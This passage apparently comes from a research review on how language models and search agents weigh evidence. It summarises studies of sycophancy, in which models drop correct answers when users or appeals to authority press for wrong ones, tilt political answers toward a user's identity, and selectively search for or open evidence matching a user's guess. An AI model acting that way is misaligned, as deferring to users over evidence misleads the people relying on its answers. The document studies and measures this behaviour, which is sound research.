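Naphade also reports that larger models change their minds less, but this finding is doubtful. The measure is supposed to average the size of the change on each question, ignoring direction. For Llama 3.1 70B it is 0.0074, almost the same as the difference between the model's average "yes" probability with and without documents (0.688 and 0.681). This suggests that shifts towards "yes" and shifts towards "no" cancelled out. If so, a model could change its answers a great deal and still score low on this measure.

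Asking a model which evidence influenced it is not a reliable way to find out. Llama 3.1 70B correctly named, on only 26% of questions, the document whose removal would change its answer most. Wan and colleagues likewise found little relationship between a paragraph's win-rate and how convincing a model rated it.

Even when a model identifies opposing evidence, that evidence may not affect its verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models listed the evidence for and against a claim and then judged it, and they could answer that the evidence conflicted. GPT-5.6 Terra gave a one-sided verdict on 27 claims where the evidence conflicted, and for 18 of them its list included evidence for the other side. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 23 of 33. The models may have been following their priors, or they may just tend to avoid answering that the evidence conflicts.

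#### When resistance is reasonable

A model's prior view may summarize thousands of documents it saw in training, so a few new ones should not always overturn it. Researchers can test whether the model resists new evidence appropriately by asking it questions with known answers and checking whether it keeps its correct answers more often than its wrong ones when documents contradict them.

*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tests how a model responds to evidence against its own answer, using 746 medical exam questions on which Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, had given the same answer on every attempt. When the model received counter-evidence and a neutral instruction, its majority answer changed in 12.0% of the cases where it had been wrong and 3.6% of the cases where it had been right. Instructing it to argue the opposite side, without giving it any documents, changed none of its majority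 answers.

The content of the documents therefore mattered, and the model gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, but it still kept 88% of the wrong ones. The test covered only one small model, and it can't be repeated on most contested questions because they have no answer key.

### Evidence for and against the model's last answer

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) directly compares evidence that agrees with a model's view with evidence that contradicts it. The conversations use invented words, so the model cannot have an opinion from training. For example, the model might read that members of a made-up class normally have a certain property, and that a particular object belongs to the class. It concludes that the object has the property. It then receives further facts one at a time, some of which override the general rule. The model's prior before each new fact is its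 last answer.

The measure is a difference in accuracy:

bias gap = accuracy when new evidence supports a "yes" − accuracy when new evidence defeats a "yes"

The study tested nine models, one of them with extended reasoning both on and off. Nearly all handled supporting evidence better than opposing evidence. On problems about general rules and exceptions, the gap ranged from about zero to 0.94. GPT-5.1 had the largest gap, and it revised its answer correctly only 3.5% of the time when the evidence supported a "no".

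Several models labelled a fact as weakening the conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening, but gave the correct new answer for only 20.3% of them.

Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a tendency to repeat the earlier answer would produce the same result. The correct response to supporting evidence is to keep saying "yes", while defeating evidence requires the model to change its answer. A model that ignored every new fact and repeated itself would get every supporting case right and every defeating case wrong, for a gap of 1, without judging contrary evidence more harshly. A fairer comparison would start from "unknown", where evidence in either direction requires a change of answer.

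Reasoning before answering helped in one case, reducing Qwen3-32B's gap on these problems from 0.67 with extended reasoning off to 0.01 with it on. So at least some of the failure seems to come from answering too quickly rather than from a fixed resistance to change. On controversial questions, Naphade found that asking models to reason step by step barely changed their probabilities. The two tasks are very different, since the invented problems have a correct answer that the model can work out and most of the controversial questions don't.

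### Giving a model a reason to prefer an answer

In people, a prior belief and a wish for a particular conclusion are hard to separate. Pate and colleagues tried to induce the wish in models with the cues from their four political experiments, such as telling them to expect to have to justify a party affiliation. They gave ten models the same information, arguments and instructions as the original participants, without assigning the models a personality or political identity.

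To compare models with people, they ranked the experimental conditions by average response and calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and −1 if they are opposite. Only three of the 22 correlations for policy opinions were positive and statistically significant:

| Model | Experiment | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Energy law | 0.53 |
| Mistral 8x7B | Energy law | 0.42 |
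| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Oil drilling and immigration | 0.31 |

One correlation for each model in each experiment would have made 40, but Pate and colleagues excluded a model from an analysis if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any condition, which removed 18. Only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave enough answers in all four experiments. Claude 4.5 Haiku did not give enough in any.

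In the energy law experiment, Claude 3 Haiku failed to respond only in conditions that gave it a directional goal, so the missing answers were not random. It may have declined to answer because of the goal, and excluding those cases would hide this.

The results are good evidence that these models are poor substitutes for human survey participants. They are weaker evidence that models do not use motivated reasoning, since a model's biases could differ from human ones. A cue to justify a party affiliation may also have little effect on a model that has no party. Pate and colleagues note that earlier studies found effects resembling motivated reasoning when researchers assigned models a political identity or a professional role.

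The replication also does not show whether models discount documents that contradict their prior views. It varied the goals and information in the prompt but did not compare how each model weighed evidence for and against its own prior view.

### False alarms and false assurances in code

Liu and Gao's code audits offer a non-political example. The clearest case was the model deepseek-chat, which disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers (78 of 97) but false assurances in 28% (23 of 83).

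The difference was mostly in whether the model checked a claim. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately, it became much better at catching false assurances, refuting 76% of them along with 79% of the false alarms. But it was still too harsh on warnings, wrongly refuting 45% of the true concerns compared with 2% of the true assurances.

Priors do not explain the pattern well. Two of the models, qwen-plus and deepseek-flash, leaned strongly towards calling code vulnerable. Even with accurate notes, they correctly cleared only 31% and 37% of the functions that programmers had fixed. If models mainly dispute claims that contradict their leaning, both should have disputed false assurances of safety more often than false alarms. Qwen-plus did, disputing 45% of the false assurances and 36% of the false alarms, but deepseek-flash disputed only 14% of the false assurances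 and 49% of the false alarms.

A strong prior limited how much the evidence could change a model's verdicts. The model kimi-k2.6 called nearly everything vulnerable, and notes giving false alarms or false assurances didn't change its verdicts much. It still disputed the false alarms in 53% of its answers and the false assurances in 58%, so an auditor who looked only at its verdicts would miss how often it questioned the notes.

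### The missing conclusion swap

The most direct test would be a conclusion swap, which reverses a document's conclusion and changes nothing else, as Kahan and colleagues did with their tables. A researcher could give a model a study whose finding agrees with its prior, give it the same study with the opposite finding in a separate conversation, and compare how much each version changes the model's odds.

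No published study seems to have done this with language models and contested questions, though some have come close. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models review identical scientific papers but changed the authors' identities instead of the findings. *Tampered ML* changes the methods. MillStone and GroupQA use real documents for each side, so one side may have better evidence.

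Liu and Gao come closest, because they tested matched claims in both directions. However, false assurances may be harder to refute than false alarms. When told to check, deepseek-chat refuted similar shares of the individual claims of each kind, but out of 57 pairs of functions, it refuted every false alarm in 48 and every false assurance in 36. This difference in difficulty may explain some of the original difference.

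## How the user's preferred answer affects the weight given to evidence

Researchers can also keep the documents fixed and change only what the user believes or how the user words the question. If the answer changes, the user's view has influenced it. But this doesn't prove that the model judged any document differently.

Suppose a model starts at even odds on whether aspartame causes cancer and reads two equally good studies, one finding a link and one finding none, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of its finding. The user believes there is no link. The model might count this opinion as extra evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which makes "no link" 70% likely. Or it might give the opinion no weight but find fault with the "link" study, cutting that study's likelihood ratio from 3 to 9/7. The odds of "no link" are then 3 ÷ (9/7) = 7/3, so the probability is again 70%, but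 only in this second case does the user's belief make the model weigh the two studies unequally.

Changing the number of studies separates the two:

| Studies on each side | Probability of "no link" if the opinion counts as evidence | Probability of "no link" if the model discounts opposing studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 70% | 99% |

A user's belief can also change what a system looks for, as when someone gives a search agent a wrong hypothesis. In the experiments below, any documents were already in the model's input.

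### Climate claims under user pressure

In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) tested whether evidence keeps a model from giving in to a user who disputes it. They used 770 claims from the Fourth and Fifth US National Climate Assessments, official reports in which experts rate their confidence in each finding as very high, high, medium or low. For each claim, the model had to choose the rating the experts gave.

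Some prompts contained only the claim. Others added a summary of the evidence, then a section on uncertainties and research gaps, and finally the experts' explanation of their confidence. This explanation uses the report's standard terms for confidence, so it largely reveals the answer.

The user either expressed no view or pressed for a wrong rating in one of three ways:

- **Direct belief:** the user claimed to know the research and stated the wrong rating.
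- **Sceptical challenge:** the user said the correct rating seemed off and asked if the model was sure.
- **Appeal to authority:** the user said that several researchers supported the wrong rating.

The wrong rating was always far from the experts' rating. The user argued for low confidence if the experts had high or very high confidence, and for very high confidence otherwise. Koneru and colleagues tested 19 models on all 16 combinations of the four amounts of text and four user settings. The models had 0.27 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards.

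Without pressure, more text usually improved accuracy. When models were given the claim without evidence, an appeal to authority cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52.9% to 4.3% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 50.5% to 7.4%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell only from 31.8% to 28.3% under the same appeal, but it fell to 14.7% under a sceptical challenge. Since these prompts contained no evidence, a harsher reading of evidence can't explain the drops.

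Adding text under the appeal to authority had mixed effects:

| Model | Claim only | Plus evidence | Plus research gaps | Plus explanation of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

Koneru and colleagues emphasize the third column of figures, where listing the research gaps made Gemma and Llama more likely to give in to the user. Perhaps admitting uncertainty makes it easier to agree with a user who calls the evidence weak. Giving a caveat more weight when it suits the user would be an asymmetry that depends on the user. But both models had already lost accuracy when the evidence summary was added to the prompt, so the gaps explain at most part of the loss.

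Larger models did not always resist better. Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-4B scored 0% when given only the claim and an appeal to authority, while the smaller Gemma-3-270M scored 54.2% with or without pressure. The smaller model's score probably doesn't reflect resistance, because the experts rated 53.9% of the claims "high" and a model that always answered "high" would score about the same. The largest Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 36% with only the claim and 66.5% with all the text.

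The study also measured how far off the ratings were, using the ranked probability score:

RPS = (*P*₁ − *O*₁)² + (*P*₂ − *O*₂)² + (*P*₃ − *O*₃)²

With the ratings in order from very high to low, *P*ₖ is the probability the model gives to the first *k* ratings combined, and *O*ₖ is 1 if the correct rating is among them and 0 if not. If the correct rating is "very high", a model that is certain of "high" scores 1 and a model that is certain of "low" scores 3. Scores tended to get worse under the most damaging kinds of pressure, partly because the user always argued for a distant rating, so a model that gave in would make a large error.

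The prompts may have made the models' assessments seem to change more than they did. Each pressure message ended with "Please rate it accordingly", so some models may simply have been following an instruction. The models also had to answer with a single letter. This restriction may matter because *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when models can't finish reasoning, giving in to a user and correcting a real mistake look like one general tendency to change answers. When models have room to reason, the two can be told apart, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Koneru and colleagues could not have observed useful self-correction in response to the user, because the user was always wrong.

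### The same health documents with differently worded questions

People often reveal what they believe in how they ask a question. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such wording with 49 health questions that have established answers, 22 about COVID-19 and 27 about other treatments. They worded each question in three ways. For "Can dupixent treat eczema?", where the answer is yes, the wording that agreed with the answer said the user's doctor had recommended the drug for eczema and asked how it works. The wording that disagreed said the user had heard this and didn't believe it. For treatments that don't work, they swapped the two templates.

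They then gave the models one document at a time. Helpful documents supported the correct answer and harmful ones contradicted it. A separate model classified the stance of each written response. The table shows how often three of the six models gave the correct answer on the 27 general health questions.

| Model | Document supplied | Wording agrees with correct answer | Neutral wording | Wording disagrees |
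|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 92.5% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Helpful | 97.4% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Harmful | 50.9% | 37.7% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 85.2% | 81.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | Helpful | 96.9% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | Harmful | 47.4% | 43.4% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None | 81.6% | 63.0% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Helpful | 98.2% | 92.6% | 84.3% |
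| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Harmful | 53.1% | 33.7% | 22.9% |

Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that accuracy is always highest when the wording agrees with the correct answer and lowest when it disagrees, but their figures include exceptions. With helpful documents on COVID-19, GPT-5 was right 86.0% of the time when the wording agreed with the correct answer and 95.8% of the time when it disagreed.

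The documents usually affected accuracy more than the wording of the question did. With a neutral question, replacing a helpful document with a harmful one lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 60 percentage points. When eight of ten passages were helpful, GPT-4.1 was nearly always right, however the user worded the question.

A rough calculation suggests that the user's wording did not influence answers by making the models trust agreeable documents more. When GPT-4.1 was given a harmful document, its odds of missing the correct answer rose about twelvefold if the wording opposed the document, but only about fourfold if the wording agreed with it. Greater trust in agreeable documents would produce the opposite pattern. All six models showed the same pattern on these questions, though the difference was slight for DeepSeek. This evidence is weak because the figures without documents come from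 only 27 answers per wording, and averaging easy and hard questions together can distort changes in odds.

The templates also mix the user's belief with other influences. "My doctor told me" reports an expert's opinion, which is some evidence, and a question about how a treatment works can lead the model to explain the treatment rather than check whether it works. The study shows that users can get different answers from the same document, but not how much of the difference comes from their beliefs.

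### Claims from users and claims from documents

In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) directly compared the influence of users and documents. They gave 27 models multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge and school mathematics. A prompt could include a claim about the answer from the user, a document, both or neither, and each claim could be right or wrong.

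One study estimated how much claims from users and documents affected a model's odds of answering correctly. For GPT-4o mini on everyday knowledge, a correct claim from the user multiplied those odds by about 12, and a correct claim from a document multiplied them by about 18. The ratio of user to document influence was therefore 0.66, where a value below 1 means the document had more influence. The ratio was below 1 in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, with an average of 0.895 across all 54. It ranged from 0.43 for one version of Qwen3-4B to 1.55 for Llama 3.1 70B before post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant).

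Post-training lowered this ratio from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama family and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3, shifting influence from users to documents. If post-training mainly taught models to please users, the ratio should have risen. Post-training may still make models more sycophantic in other ways.

The models favored documents over users but were poor at rejecting wrong claims from either. On average, they kept a correct answer only 41% of the time when the user made a wrong claim and 31% when a document did. When their own answer was wrong, they adopted 87% of correct claims from users and 90% of those from documents.

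The preference for documents nearly disappeared when the claims included details relevant to the question instead of just naming an answer. The average ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.97 on everyday knowledge and from 0.84 to 0.99 on mathematics. Calling something a document seems to matter less when the text sounds plausible.

A ratio below 1 does not rule out user-dependent asymmetry. The model behind these estimates is

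log odds of a correct answer = baseline + effect of the model's own knowledge + effect of the user's claim + effect of the document's claim

It assumes that a document has the same effect whether or not the user agrees with it. Capturing user-dependent asymmetry would require an interaction term between the user's claim and the document's. A system could rely mostly on documents and still apply a stricter standard to those whose conclusions the user dislikes.

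### How much of the shift is specific to the user

BASIL, the method by Atwell and colleagues described earlier, separates deference to the user from ordinary updating by attributing the same opinion to the user and to a third person. For example, one prompt might say that a person with a common first name believes an action is immoral, and another would replace the name with "I".

The measure is a change in log odds:

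user effect = ln[*p*ᵤ/(1 − *p*ᵤ)] − ln[*p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ)]

Here *p*ᵤ is the probability in the model's answer when the user holds the opinion, and *p*ₜ is the probability when a third person holds it. The third-person effect is the difference between *p*ₜ and the probability when no opinion is given.

Log odds avoid the ceiling problem of percentages. A change of 0.40 in log odds multiplies the odds by about 1.5, whether the model moves from 50% to 60% or from 95% to 96.6%. In Bayes' rule, the user effect is the logarithm of the extra factor by which the model multiplies the odds because the opinion is the user's.

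Atwell and colleagues used three kinds of question: how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral and whether it is acceptable in a particular culture. Each prompt included some evidence, such as the country or an invented detail that made one outcome more likely.

| Model | Third-person effect | User effect | Extra factor for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 3.2 |
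| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.07 |

The user effect was statistically significant for all six models, but for the last two it was tiny. The small Llama models moved slightly away from a third person's opinion, so their large shifts towards the user are hard to explain as ordinary use of testimony. The highest user effect, 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, is not very stable, as it fell to 0.35 when the researchers asked each question five times.

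BASIL also checks whether a model's probabilities follow Bayes' rule. The model estimates how likely an outcome is before seeing the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't happen. These estimates determine the probability it should give after seeing the evidence. Adding the user's opinion usually increased the error if the model had already moved too far towards the user's side. It usually reduced the error if the model had not moved far enough, but for the wrong reason. BASIL leaves the opinion out of the calculation, so even a reasonable response to an informed user can count as an error.

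These results show that models give a user's opinion more weight than a stranger's, but not that they discount evidence the user dislikes. BASIL asks for the likelihood of the evidence only without the user's opinion. To test for discounting, it would also have to ask with the opinion included and compare the two likelihoods.

### The in-context updating account

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that agreeing with a user's false claim mostly reflects a general tendency to revise answers based on whatever the prompt contains. They tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on difficult multiple-choice questions that each model had first answered correctly. They then added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option and varied who made it.

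The models often adopted a wrong answer when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool, and far less often when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models were trying to please an audience. They told each model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. However, they also told the models in both cases that the score depended only on correctness, which may have removed much of the incentive to please. A habit learned from human approval could also persist when no user will see the answer.

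In a further experiment on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers found 1,000 weights (the learned numbers inside a model) that supported agreement with users, and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. Their general abilities stayed about the same. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples. Deferring to users and accepting credible corrections therefore seem to rely on some of the same weights, but far from all of them.

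If this account is right, a model with a low sycophancy score may simply be reluctant to accept any suggestion. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time, but Opus 5 also accepted only 27% of suggestions from credible sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were correct. Training against sycophancy can have a similar drawback.

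The disagreement with BASIL is smaller than it looks, because both studies find some extra deference to the user. Shapira and colleagues also found that users persuade models with an unsupported claim more often than neutral third parties do. The studies differ in how much importance they give this deference, and a user looks less influential when compared with an expert than when compared with a stranger.

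The two explanations predict different responses when a user disputes a document. If the model treats the user's claim as more evidence, it may overrate the claim but still assess the document fairly. If it is trying to justify the answer the user wants, it would be expected to start finding fault with the document. Siding with a reliable source over the user is evidence against complete deference, but the model could still have trusted that source less than it would have if the user had agreed with it. The experiment did not test this.

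### Stated opinions and identity labels

Users may also reveal who they are without saying what they think. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 450 US policy dilemmas. For each dilemma, they gave the models a short invented news item with facts supporting both sides. In one item, investment in new renewable energy projects rose 22% after stricter air quality standards, and manufacturers' compliance costs rose 12%.

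They then added a first-person opinion from the user, a description of the user's political group, both or neither. The descriptions covered nine groups identified by the Pew Research Center, such as "Progressive Left" and "Committed Conservatives". A panel of three models, including two of the 13 tested, rated the political stance of each response from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

To measure sensitivity, Fu and colleagues subtracted the average shift caused by left-leaning cues from the average shift caused by right-leaning ones.

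| Model | Sensitivity to identity | Sensitivity to opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative figure means Kimi K2.5 moved away from the user's stated opinion. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between sensitivity to identity and sensitivity to stated opinions was −0.76, so the models most affected by identity tended to be the least affected by opinions. With only 13 models, the strength of this relationship is uncertain, but a test that used only stated opinions would miss how strongly Kimi K2.5 responds to identity.

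An identity label is a poor guide to what a user wants to hear. When a user from the "Committed Conservatives" group expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 still moved 6.9 points to the right, following the group's usual politics rather than the user's stated opinion. For most models, the identity label and the stated opinion together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

This study also provides some evidence about how models use documents. The judges found that 9% of responses left out one side's facts or arguments while presenting the other's when the model had no user information. This rose to 20% with an identity label, 28% with an opinion and 39% with both. In the air quality example, such a response might report the rise in investment and omit the rise in costs.

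A model can omit a fact without judging it more harshly. The models had at most 200 words, and a short reply to an argument will tend to focus on the points it raises. Fu and colleagues did not test the same opinion attributed to a third person, so the experiment can't distinguish a tendency to agree with the user from a tendency to reuse whatever argument is in the prompt. Still, the facts in the news item stayed the same, and the models used them less evenly when they were given information about the user's politics.

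### A changed answer or harsher scrutiny

Another way to isolate the user's influence is to present the same argument twice, once as a user's objection and once without a user. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, did this with eight models. They took two models' conflicting answers to a multiple-choice question, each with its full reasoning. In one version, the user replied to the first model's answer with the second model's reasoning. In the other, the first model saw both answers together and judged which was more accurate.

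On average, the models adopted the opposing answer 56.1% of the time when it came from a user and 43.6% of the time when they judged both answers side by side. GPT-4.1 abandoned correct answers in 23.5% of cases after a user's objection and in 13.4% when judging. Only GPT-4o mini adopted the opposing answer more often when judging.

The same argument can carry different weight in a conversation than in a comparison. But the two versions also differ in ways unrelated to the user's wishes. In the conversation, the opposing argument comes last, after the model has already given an answer. Attributing the objection to a third person, while keeping it in the same position, would help separate the effect of the user's wishes from these other effects.

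When the user only asserted an answer ("The answer should be" followed by a letter), this succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for a full argument. That is hard to reconcile with models carefully assessing the user's reasons, though they may also have read the assertion as an instruction. Models did respond to the quality of arguments to some extent. In a sample of 319 cases, the arguments that persuaded them were better on average, relative to the model's original reasoning, than those that did not.

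Most of the studies measure a changed answer, and none directly measures how hard a model looks for flaws in a document:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Evidence about scrutiny of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Koneru and colleagues | Choice of confidence rating | None |
| Amirshahi and colleagues | Stance of the answer | Indirect, from comparing answers with and without a document |
| Li and colleagues | Choice of answer after claims from users and documents | None |
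| Atwell and colleagues | Change in stated probability | None |
| Shapira and colleagues | Adoption of a suggested answer | None |
| Fu and colleagues | Political stance and omission of one side's facts | Partial, because omission may not reflect a judgement of quality |
| Kim and Khashabi | Adoption of the same argument in two settings | Partial, and about arguments rather than documents |

Taber and Lodge measured how closely people scrutinized each argument by counting the objections those people raised to it. A language model could be tested similarly by giving it the same study in two conversations, with users who hope for opposite conclusions, and comparing the flaws it reports.

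## How search agents choose documents and decide when to stop

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the documents. A search agent chooses its own, so it can judge every page it reads fairly and still give a lopsided answer. Suppose there are ten equally good, independent studies of aspartame, five that find a link with cancer and five that find none, and each favors its own conclusion by a likelihood ratio of 3. An agent that starts at even odds, reads three "no link" studies and one "link" study, and weighs all four correctly will end at odds of 9 to 1 against a link, or a 90% probability of no link. If it had read all ten, it would have ended at 50%.

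The agent's error was, in effect, to give a weight of 1 to the six studies it never opened. It made no identifiable mistake in how it treated any of the other four. Such a sample can arise because the query repeats the user's premise, the search engine returns pages that agree with the query, or the agent stops before it reaches the remaining studies.

### Search results that agree with the question

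In *FVA-RAG*, Ravishankara (2025) uses the term "retrieval sycophancy" for the tendency of search results to support the user's premise. The paper's example is the question "What are the health benefits of eating glass?" A retriever that scores similarity looks for text close to "health benefits", "eating" and "glass", so it may rank satire or an old myth above a page on internal injuries.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. Ravishankara built a system that drafts an answer, searches for evidence against it and revises the draft if it finds a contradiction. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, the system answered about 80% correctly, compared with 71% to 74% for two other retrieval methods. Those figures do not measure which side the retrieved pages took, and the other two methods might have found balanced pages but drawn wrong answers from them.

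*Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) measured the pages themselves, using about 17,000 news articles with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles on each story. A language model wrote pairs of questions about the same aspect of the same story, one from each side. In a pair about a higher US minimum wage, the two questions were whether the rise was a fair way to reduce inequality and whether it would distribute job losses unfairly.

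All six retrievers returned more articles that shared the question's political lean. The lean of a set of ten results is

lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / 10

The right-leaning question in a pair produced a lean 0.023 to 0.045 higher on average, depending on the retriever. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2, so the effect equals about one swapped article in every four to nine pairs. Most of the effect remained after Tang and colleagues accounted for partisan vocabulary. Real questions from Reddit showed a tilt in the same direction.

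This effect is small, and part of it may just be good retrieval. A person who asks about job losses needs articles about job losses, and right-leaning outlets may publish more of them. This differs greatly from the glass example, where the premise is absurd and few sensible pages share its wording. But Tang and colleagues measured single searches, and a small tilt could grow over the series of searches an agent runs.

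Retrievers can also have priors, since many of them are language models. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, gave eight retrievers factual questions and passages that differed only in the answer they named. The retrievers gave higher scores to passages naming the answer that they themselves rated as likely, even when the passage did not state the relation the question was about. A neutral question therefore does not guarantee neutral results, although nobody seems to have repeated this test on contested questions.

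### A wrong guess in a fictional world

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) followed agents through every step of a search. A program generated 1,000 small fictional worlds by filling templates with invented names and dates, so the models could not know the answers from training. Each world had 19 to 29 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long. The agents had a keyword search, which returned up to three titles with short snippets, and a tool for opening one document in full.

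In 200 of these worlds, the documents disagreed about who wrote a certain work. Three firsthand records from the time named the correct author, and three later records named someone else. Ten models each received the question twice, once alone and once with a wrong guess from a user who was unsure and asked the agent to check. The agent could search or open documents eight times in total.

Xiao and Yu labelled every document in advance, so they could record separately whether counter-evidence (here, a document naming the correct author) appeared in the search results, whether the agent opened it, and what the agent answered. The table shows the six models that became less accurate. The arrows run from searches without a guess to searches with a wrong guess.

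| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Counter-evidence retrieved | Counter-evidence opened | Adopted the wrong author after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66% | 58% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
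| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75% | 75.5% → 74% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 5% → 18% |

The agents lost similar amounts of accuracy but made different mistakes. Luna and Sol mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence. When Sol opened some, it never followed the user's guess. Qwen3-Next usually had counter-evidence in its results but left it unopened. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku usually opened it and were then much more likely to side with the user anyway. The last column warrants some caution because searches in which an agent opened counter-evidence may differ in other ways from those in which it did not.

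Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed no detectable loss. Xiao and Yu excluded the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because it returned too many empty responses and returned them more often without a guess than with one.

Luna went wrong by searching for the wrong author. With a guess from the user, 79% of its queries contained that author's name, compared with 14% without one. The guess also raised the share of searches that returned more documents for the wrong author than for the right one, from 40% to 84%. A keyword search for a name mostly returns documents that contain it. Searching for the name is still a natural way to check a guess, and people in rule-discovery experiments likewise tend to test cases that fit their own hypothesis. Xiao and Yu cannot tell whether Luna was trying to confirm the guess or merely repeating the user's words in a search tool that matches them literally.

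Correct guesses raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points. Luna again changed the most, following the user's guesses whether they were right or wrong. Given its 30.5-point gain, its accuracy must have been below about 70% without a guess, and it was no more than about 26% with a wrong one.

Xiao and Yu also asked the models to state a hypothesis of their own before searching. This changed accuracy much less, by between −6 and +9.5 points, and the only detectable change was GLM-5's improvement. Having a hypothesis may therefore not be enough to lower accuracy. However, the models' hypotheses differed from the user's in content and in how often they were right, so the comparison does not isolate the user's influence. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the harm from a wrong guess could come from confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy.

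These were factual questions with one correct answer, on which a user's belief might well be informative. A contested question would have more and longer documents and no answer key. An agent would also have to judge a study's methods, which an 18-word document does not include. The experiment shows that a few words from a user can change which evidence an agent collects, but it gives little idea of how large the change would be on a question about aspartame.

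### The order of results

In another 200 worlds, Xiao and Yu gave no guess and changed only the order of the results on the first page. The page always had one document supporting a wrong answer, one supporting the right answer and one neutral document. The agents could make only three searches or document openings.

With the wrong document on top, nine of the ten models adopted the wrong answer more often, by between 7.6 points (GLM-5) and 66 points (MiniMax). The result for Fable 5 was too uncertain to interpret. The three models that had resisted a wrong guess were also wrong more often, Opus 5 by 26 points, Sonnet 4.6 by 16.5 and Sonnet 5 by 15.

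When Xiao and Yu instead gave the models all the evidence in full in the prompt, leaving nothing to search for, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect of order (7.5 points). A test that supplies the documents may therefore miss a weakness that appears when the same model has to search for them.

When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 searches. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58, but it did in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax opened the right document in 181 searches and still adopted the wrong answer in 66% of them.

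The experiment's design partly explains this result. These worlds contained three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one, and an agent with three actions could hardly have counted them. An agent that had read one document on each side had little reason to prefer either answer. Declining to choose was arguably the best response, and GLM-5 did so in 89% of its searches. The experiment does show that when agents chose, many based their choice on the order of the documents, which Kelly considered unreasonable in people.

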